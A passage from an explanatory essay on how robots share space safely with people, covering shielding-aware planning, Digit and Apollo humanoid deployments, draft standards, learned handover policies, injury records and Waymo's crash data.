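In the aisle example, a filter might brake hard whenever it can't rule out a collision. Some people yield so late that the filter has already braked. If this happens in 20 per cent of yields and each one loses 5 seconds instead of saving 3, the average saving from going first falls from 13p − 10 to 11.4p − 10. At p = 0.9, a planner that ignores the filter predicts an average saving of 1.7 seconds, but the actual average is 0.26. The robot could instead approach more slowly, which saves only 2 seconds after a yield but never triggers the filter early. This would save 0.8 seconds on average, but a planner that ignores the filter would never choose it because it predicts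 a larger saving from the faster approach.

In SHARP, short for Shielding-Aware Robust Planning, the planner makes this comparison. SHARP's filter replaces an unsafe action with an emergency manoeuvre. The planner minimises the expected cost

E[ Σₖ ℓ(xₖ, uₖ) ], with uₖ = filter(xₖ, planned actionₖ)

where xₖ is the state at step k and ℓ is the cost of each step. The cost therefore applies to what the robot will do after the filter has checked the plan. To predict when the filter will intervene, the planner keeps a belief about the person's intention and about β, the reliability of the noisily rational model. Like the probing planner by Hu and Fisac, it searches a small tree of possible futures and updates its belief along each branch. It chooses branches that lead to clearly different outcomes. Each plan took about 60 milliseconds.

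Hu and colleagues tested SHARP in simulated overtaking and at a simulated intersection, each with 50 human trajectories recorded by the self-driving car company Waymo. They compared it with a planner that had the same filter and the same predictions of the human driver's behaviour, plus a tuned penalty for getting too close. SHARP's average cost was at least 16 per cent lower, and it triggered the filter less often. In one overtaking run, SHARP predicted that the other driver would move to the right, stayed behind in the left lane until they did, and then passed.

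Both planners had the same filter, so the comparison is an unusually good measure of the benefit of anticipating it. Penalising closeness was a poor substitute, because a car can be close without triggering the filter and can trigger it from further away. The 16 per cent refers to the planner's own cost function, not to time saved.

SHARP also assumes that people do not react to the robot and that the robot observes them perfectly. It still did better than the rival method when simulated drivers reacted to the car, but real sensors would make the filter's interventions harder to predict. Handling several people at once would need faster computation.

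### Where the conflict remains

In each of these experiments, the slower method ignored useful information. The shortest-path robot ignored where the person was, the random scheduler ignored where the operator was going, and the method compared with SHARP ignored when its own filter would brake. Using such information can improve speed without weakening any safety rule, and sometimes improves safety as well.

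Once a robot makes good use of what it knows, a stricter safety limit slows it down. Suppose the warehouse tightens its limit to one contact in 100,000 encounters. The probability of yielding must then be at least 0.99, but even the attentive pickers yield only 98 per cent of the time. The robot with the perfect camera has to wait for everybody again and loses the 1.4 seconds it was saving. To regain them, it would need brakes or a filter that made contact after a refusal rarer, because no estimate of willingness can make people yield more often.

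Speed and safety are hardest to reconcile when the robot can't choose another route, job or time. In a room with 0.8 people per square metre, neighbours are typically about 1.1 m apart, so a robot that must keep a metre from everyone can't cross. The designer can make the robot light and slow enough that a bump does no harm, or schedule the crossing for after lunch, when the room is less crowded.

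## What robots in use rely on, and what their record shows

The robots in those experiments predicted where a person would go or whether that person would make room. Humanoid robots working in factories and warehouses rely on simpler protection. Their makers describe barriers that keep people out and, in the newest models, sensors that detect anyone nearby so that the robot can stop.

### From barriers to person detection

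Digit is a two-legged robot that moves bins and parts. Its maker, Agility Robotics, says in *Built for the Real World* that the third generation had only a remote emergency stop. The company then added an external safety controller, but the robot could fall over if communication failed. Later robots carry a safety PLC (programmable logic controller), a separate industrial computer that intervenes if the main software makes a bad decision. It can bring the robot to a controlled stop before cutting the power. Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations* reports that Digit's safety functions meet performance level d, which ISO 10218 generally requires.

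Agility still did not consider this enough to protect people nearby, so every Digit it had deployed before the fifth generation worked behind physical barriers. A barrier protects people without the robot having to estimate anything about them, so it works as well for someone who is tired or stubborn as for anyone else. But it takes up floor space and prevents people and robots from working together. In Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026), Agility's Daniel Diez argues that a warehouse can't hold 150 robots if each needs its own plexiglass walls.

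In September 2026, Agility unveiled Digit 5, a robot it designed to work near people without barriers. The robot uses cameras and an onboard computer to detect people. *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that it may move out of an approaching person's way, stand still while they pass, or sit down. It also gives visible and audible warnings before it moves. *Agility Robotics Wants To Make 500 Humanoid Robots Safe, Not Just One* (Koetsier, 2026) adds that a supervisor will be able to stop the robot with a handheld device, and that other systems will give it information beyond what its own sensors provide. Agility is due to start shipping Digit 5 in 2027.

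Digit sits down because a two-legged robot needs power to stay upright, whereas a robot arm on a bench can brake and stay where it is. If sitting takes 2 seconds, a person walking towards Digit at 1.6 m/s covers 3.2 m in that time, so Digit has to start sitting while they are at least that far away. If an arm stops in 0.4 seconds, the person covers only 0.64 m. Claims Journal describes legged humanoids as less predictable than similar robots on wheels, and a bigger risk near people.

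Agility calls its goal "cooperative safety", by which it means robots and people sharing a space at a safe distance without barriers. The protection it advertises depends on detecting people and responding to their presence, and has little to do with their willingness to cooperate. Agility's account and the press reports describe no estimate of what a person wants, can do or will agree to, though the company may have software it hasn't described.

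Even a simple prediction could save such a robot a lot of time. Suppose 60 people an hour come near it, and it loses 15 seconds each time it sits and gets up again, or 5 seconds if it only stands still. It would lose 15 minutes an hour if it sat for everyone, but only about 8 if it could tell that 40 of them were just passing and stood still for those. A filter would still have to check that the robot could sit in time if one of the 40 turned towards it.

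### Plans for a thousand robots

The logistics company GXO will test Apptronik's humanoid robot Apollo in working warehouses from 2027, on jobs such as picking, packing and moving cases, according to Robotics & Automation News' *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (2026). If the trials meet agreed targets for safety and performance, the companies intend to introduce up to 1,000 robots over four years, starting in North America in late 2027. The Engineer's *GXO Logistics begins trials of Apptronik's Apollo humanoid robot*, which covers the companies' earlier trials, attributes Apollo's safety to control of its force and an adjustable safety zone around it. Neither protection requires knowing a person's intentions.

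A fleet of this size would also produce useful safety data. Digit has worked for more than 65,000 hours at nine customer sites, but behind barriers, so those hours can't show how safe it is beside people. Even 65,000 hours without barriers or a dangerous failure would be weak evidence. When no failures occur in N hours, the 95 per cent upper confidence limit on the failure rate is about 3/N. For 65,000 hours, that is 46 dangerous failures per million hours, and the limit for performance level d is one. Engineers establish that level mainly by analysing components and design, because confirming it by experience would take about 3 million hours without a dangerous failure. A thousand robots, each working 3,000 hours a year, would reach that total in a year.

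### A standard in draft

No existing ISO standard fully covers these machines. BSI, the British standards body, explains that the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes robots that have to balance, ISO 10218 doesn't cover the risks of moving around, and the standard for service robots doesn't cover industrial sites. ISO 25785-1, *Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, would fill this gap. It was still a working draft in June 2025, according to the Institute for Standardization of Serbia's listing, and ISO has since opened consultation on a committee draft.

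The draft covers robots that could become unstable without power, whether they have legs or wheels, but only in workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access. This first part deals with the robot itself, and a separate Part 2 will cover installing robots for particular jobs. Meeting Part 1 alone will therefore not show that a robot is safe in a particular aisle, because safety there also depends on the robot's load, the floor and the people who use the aisle. Agility proposed the new standard and is helping to write it. Makers know these machines best, but they have an interest in rules that their products can meet.

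China is considering a broader set of standards. Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026) describes a draft plan to write these standards by 2028. *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求* (周 and 张, 2026), also from Xinhua, reports that the industry ministry invited comments in December 2026 on proposals for nine mandatory standards, including ones for mechanical and electrical safety. Another, on ethics, would require informed consent for the use of personal data and set time limits for deleting it. Rules like these could affect a robot that remembers a worker's sore shoulder or past refusals from one job to the next. The proposals are plans to write standards, so the detailed requirements may change.

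Researchers have studied these questions less than they have studied collisions. Sárosi (2025), in *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, reviewed 121 studies and found that most concerned physical safety and fewer dealt with standards, cybersecurity or social effects.

### Learning to work with a partner

The planners in earlier sections represent a person's goal, ability or adaptability as a variable that the robot estimates. A rival approach omits these variables and has the robot learn from experience or examples which action suits each situation. Any knowledge of people is implicit in what the robot has learned.

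In an early test, Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) trained software agents to play a version of the cooking game Overcooked (*On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*). Agents that had practised only with copies of themselves scored well together but coordinated poorly with people. Agents that had practised with a model of human play, learned from recordings, did better with people.

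Suppose two cooks meet in a narrow kitchen and each can keep left or right. Two copies of an agent may settle on always keeping left, which works between them. If half of people keep right, the agent will block half the people it meets, and more practice with its copy will never reveal the problem.

Later methods gave the agent more varied partners. In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) trained many agents separately, so that they developed different habits, and saved earlier, less skilled versions of each. A new agent then practised with all of them, without recordings of human play or an explicit model of the person. People scored higher with this agent than with one trained by self-play or one trained with a model of human play, and they preferred it as a partner. However, they were playing a video game, where a collision only blocks the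 way.

### Robots that learn from demonstrations

For physical robots, the current version of this approach uses vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Developers train them on a wide range of robot tasks and then adapt them with demonstrations of a particular job. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Assist*, applied this to assembly work in which the robot has to judge from the scene when to help. They describe the robot's policy as

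π(a | o, l) = ∫ π(a | o, l, z) p(z | o, l) dz

where a is the robot's action, o is what it observes, l is the instruction and z is the person's intent. This has the form of planning over a belief about the person. But the model learns only the left-hand side, so it never produces the probabilities p(z | o, l) for anyone to read.

The researchers used a robot arm in three tasks. In the simplest, a person and the robot took turns placing coloured blocks. In another, the robot handed over the tools and bolts for a small chair, and had to recognise whether the person was starting with the seat or the back. The longest was assembling a radio, which involved ten exchanges of tools and parts and two steps that the robot did alone. For each task, one person demonstrated the human's part while another steered the robot, 100 times in all.

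π0.5, a model with broad earlier training, completed all ten chair assemblies. A model trained only on the chair completed half, because it had learned just one of the two possible orders. Earlier training helped less with the interaction. In the radio tests, π0.5 made no errors in handling objects after 20 demonstrations but needed up to 60 to learn handovers reliably. Xu and colleagues suggest that its earlier training included no collaboration with people.

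### Why the robot helped too soon

The robot sometimes handed over a tool before the person had held out a hand. Xu and colleagues traced these false starts to the model's planning in chunks: it predicts 16 movements at a time, carries out some of them, and then observes the scene again. If a demonstrator holding a screwdriver waits one second for the person to reach out and then moves forward, the chunk that begins during the wait includes the forward movement. The model therefore learns that a handover can begin when the person isn't ready.

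Looking again after fewer movements reduces the problem but makes the robot's motion jerkier. Xu and colleagues instead steer the model towards waiting. They find the places where the robot usually waited in the demonstrations, and near those places they change the probability of each chunk to

π_tilt(a | c) ∝ π(a | c) exp(λ r(a))

where c is the current situation and r(a) is a score, from 0 to 1, that is higher for chunks that keep the robot near its waiting place. They set λ to 2. If 10 per cent of chunks start a handover too early and score 0, and the rest score 1, the probability of a false start falls to 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × e²), or about 1.5 per cent. The robot samples 16 chunks, takes the one with the highest score and pulls it slightly towards the waiting place. Once the person reaches out, most chunks lead to a handover, so the steering has few waiting movements to favour.

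To test this, the researchers had the robot hold an object for five minutes beside a person sitting still. They ran eight trials for each setting. The robot worked at 1.5 times the speed of the demonstrations, or 15 movements a second.

| Movements before looking again | False handovers, no steering | False handovers, with steering | Drift, no steering | Drift, with steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
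| 4 (0.27 s) | 0.1 | 0.0 | 1.04 m | 0.49 m |
| 12 (0.8 s) | 0.2 | 0.1 | 2.20 m | 0.24 m |
| 16 (1.07 s) | 2.8 | 0.0 | 2.06 m | 0.07 m |

The risk also depends on the task. At one handover point in the radio assembly, a robot that made 12 movements at a time averaged seven false handovers in five minutes without steering and none with it, though each average comes from only two trials. Steering increased the robot's average response time to a real request from 0.29 to 0.40 seconds.

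### Sixteen people and a radio

Xu and colleagues then had 16 people assemble the radio with two versions of the robot, one without steering that looked again after every 4 movements and one with steering that looked again after every 12. All participants completed the assembly with both, and 11 preferred the steered robot, which they described as smoother and faster. The steered robot took significantly less time and needed fewer resets by the experimenters. It also made significantly more small mistakes, such as having to grasp a part again, but recovered from them by itself.

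The steered robot bumped people's hands more often, eight times compared with once. That is an average of 0.5 bumps per person compared with 0.06 (t(15) = 2.2, p < 0.05), a difference of about 0.55 standard deviations. Most of the bumps were light touches and nobody was hurt. Xu and colleagues attribute the bumps to the longer interval between looks, because steering has an effect only at the waiting places and seven of the eight recorded bumps happened elsewhere. Many occurred when people held out a hand higher than the demonstrators had, near the edge of the camera's view.

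The study ran several statistical tests without correcting for the higher risk of chance findings. Neither robot made a false handover, so the study mainly compares two ways of avoiding them. Questionnaires showed no significant differences between the robots, and both scored below average for usability, perhaps because they failed about once per assembly. Neither robot had an explicit model of the person, so the study can't show whether robots work better with or without one.

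### Inspecting a learned partner

Learning from demonstrations lets a factory teach a robot a new job without writing a list of goals or a model of how people pursue them. Each demonstration of the radio job took 5.5 minutes on average, so 100 demonstrations would take two people about nine hours. Designing and testing an explicit model for the same job could take much longer.

The drawback of a learned policy is that it is harder to find out why the robot did something. With an explicit model, an inspector can check whether the robot estimated that the person could hold the heavy part, and what evidence led to that estimate. The estimate may be wrong, but the inspector can find and correct a missing goal or an unrealistic β. A learned policy has no such record, so the inspector has to test its behaviour in many situations and can easily miss one, such as the hand held a little too high.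 Retraining may fix that case but change the robot's response in others, so the inspector has to repeat the tests.

The policy in the radio study also had no memory. It chose its movements from the current scene alone, so it couldn't take into account that a person had refused twice or dropped the last three parts. Memory would let it adapt to such people, but inspectors would then have to test how it responds to different histories as well as different scenes.

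Designers can avoid certifying a whole learned policy by putting a separate safety filter around it, as with any planner. For handovers, the filter would have to allow gentle contact. It could limit the force of a bump, but it would not prevent the robot from bringing the wrong tool or letting go too early. Learned policies are therefore easier to justify for passing bolts than for sharing the weight of a heavy part.

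The filter needs data on where people are, which may also come from learned software. Digit 5 uses AI to detect people, and Agility says developers should measure how often such models fail and keep monitoring them at customers' sites. EHS Today's *Why AI Should Never be Responsible for Warehouse Safety* (2026) rejects such a role for AI in its title. A fixed arm can use a simple light curtain instead of vision, but vision is harder to replace in a robot that walks around, so the dispute over walking robots is partly about how much evidence is needed to trust a learned detector.

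### What injury records count

Official records show how conventional robots hurt people. *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (Layne, 2023) found 41 deaths over 26 years, 83 per cent of them involving stationary robots. In many cases, a robot moving under its own power struck someone doing maintenance.

*Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (Sanders, Şener and Chen, 2024) examined severe injuries reported to the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration from 2015 to 2022 and found 77 accidents involving robots. Stationary robots caused 54 of them, and the injuries were mainly finger amputations and fractures of the head and torso. Mobile robots caused the other 23, and the injuries were mainly fractures of the legs and feet.

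These figures are weak evidence of how safe collaborative robots are. Employers must report an injury to this database only if it leads to a hospital stay, an amputation or the loss of an eye, so bruises from a slow arm would not appear. The database also doesn't record how many hours people spend near each kind of robot. If fenced robots caused ten injuries and collaborative ones caused two, but people spent ten times as many hours near the fenced robots, the collaborative ones would have caused twice as many injuries per hour.

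The deaths during maintenance point to a gap in most collaboration research. A technician inside a robot's fenced area is not a partner in its task, and the robot may have no model of why they are there. Cutting the robot's power and locking it off protects the technician better than having the robot estimate their intentions.

### Waymo's 271 million miles

Driverless cars have much better exposure data, because their operators know how far the cars have travelled. Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five US metropolitan areas through June 2026. Its cars had 82 per cent fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance.

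| Area | Waymo's injury crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five areas | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% |
| Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% |
| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% |

The human benchmark comes from police records of crashes and estimates of the distance people drive. It covers passenger vehicles on the kinds of road Waymo uses, excluding freeways, and gives more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo drives most. Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault but, to match the police data, leaves out those in which nothing touched its car. The reductions vary between cities mainly because the benchmarks do, so the result depends heavily on the accuracy of the benchmarks.

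Waymo raises the benchmark to allow for the estimated 32 per cent of injury crashes that people don't report to the police. Without this adjustment, the benchmark would be about 2.56 and the reduction about 74 per cent. This national estimate may not fit each city, but even a large error would leave a substantial difference. For crashes with serious injuries or deaths, Waymo made no adjustment and found a 95 per cent reduction, with about 3 crashes compared with the 58 expected from the benchmark.

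There is strong evidence that Waymo's cars crash less often than human drivers on these streets. Waymo did the analysis itself, but it used crash reports that the government publishes and lists the ones it counted, so others can check the result. In a September 2026 statement, the company called the data "unequivocal", although it acknowledges on its methods page that no perfect comparison exists.

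Waymo's safety record is much weaker evidence that modelling people works. A Waymo car doesn't get drunk or tired, and its sensors cover directions a human driver isn't looking in. With those advantages, it could avoid many crashes even if its predictions of other road users were mediocre. Injury crashes with pedestrians fell by 93 per cent, but we can't tell from that figure how many the car avoided by predicting what a pedestrian would do and how many by braking sooner once the pedestrian stepped out. To separate the two, Waymo would have to compare otherwise identical cars with different prediction software.

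Rear-end crashes fell least among the main types, from an expected 169 to 88, and made up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes. The total doesn't separate crashes in which a Waymo hit the car in front from those in which it was hit from behind. The difference matters for planning because a car that brakes for a pedestrian may keep the pedestrian safe but surprise the driver behind.

### What laboratories leave out

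Laboratory studies can change one part of a robot and keep the rest the same, which allows a comparison that road data can't provide. But the conditions in these studies are very different from those of a working day. The radio study took place in a laboratory, lasted less than an hour per person, and used participants who had agreed to help. Many of the studies of adaptability used online workers who clicked buttons and watched videos, and who could not have been hurt.

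Short sessions don't show what people learn about a robot over time. In the repeated driving experiment described earlier, people often yielded at first but later stopped. Researchers who saw only one or two encounters would have mistaken the early yielding for lasting cooperation. Volunteers also have less reason to resist a robot than workers who fear losing their jobs to it or have quotas to meet. And people treat risk differently in a safe setting, as when participants walking towards each other behaved as though a collision mattered no more than a few lost seconds.

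Small studies also can't measure rare harm. Suppose a robot injures someone once in 10,000 hours, which would be unacceptable in a large warehouse. A study in which sixteen people each spend an hour with it has a 0.16 per cent chance of recording an injury. Laboratories therefore measure closeness, bumps or unease, and it is uncertain how well these predict injuries.

A warehouse trial could combine some strengths of both kinds of evidence. The operator would give the same robots two planners, one with a model of people and one without, and alternate them between shifts while keeping the same safety filter. The trial would compare how often the filter forced the robots to stop, because injuries would be too rare to compare. If the filter stopped the robots six times an hour with one planner and five with the other, 100 hours of each would give about 600 stops against 500. A difference of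 100 is about three times what chance typically produces if the stops are independent. GXO and Apptronik have announced targets for their trials but no comparison of this kind. Meeting the targets would show that the robots work well enough to be used more widely, but not whether a better model of people would make them faster or safer.
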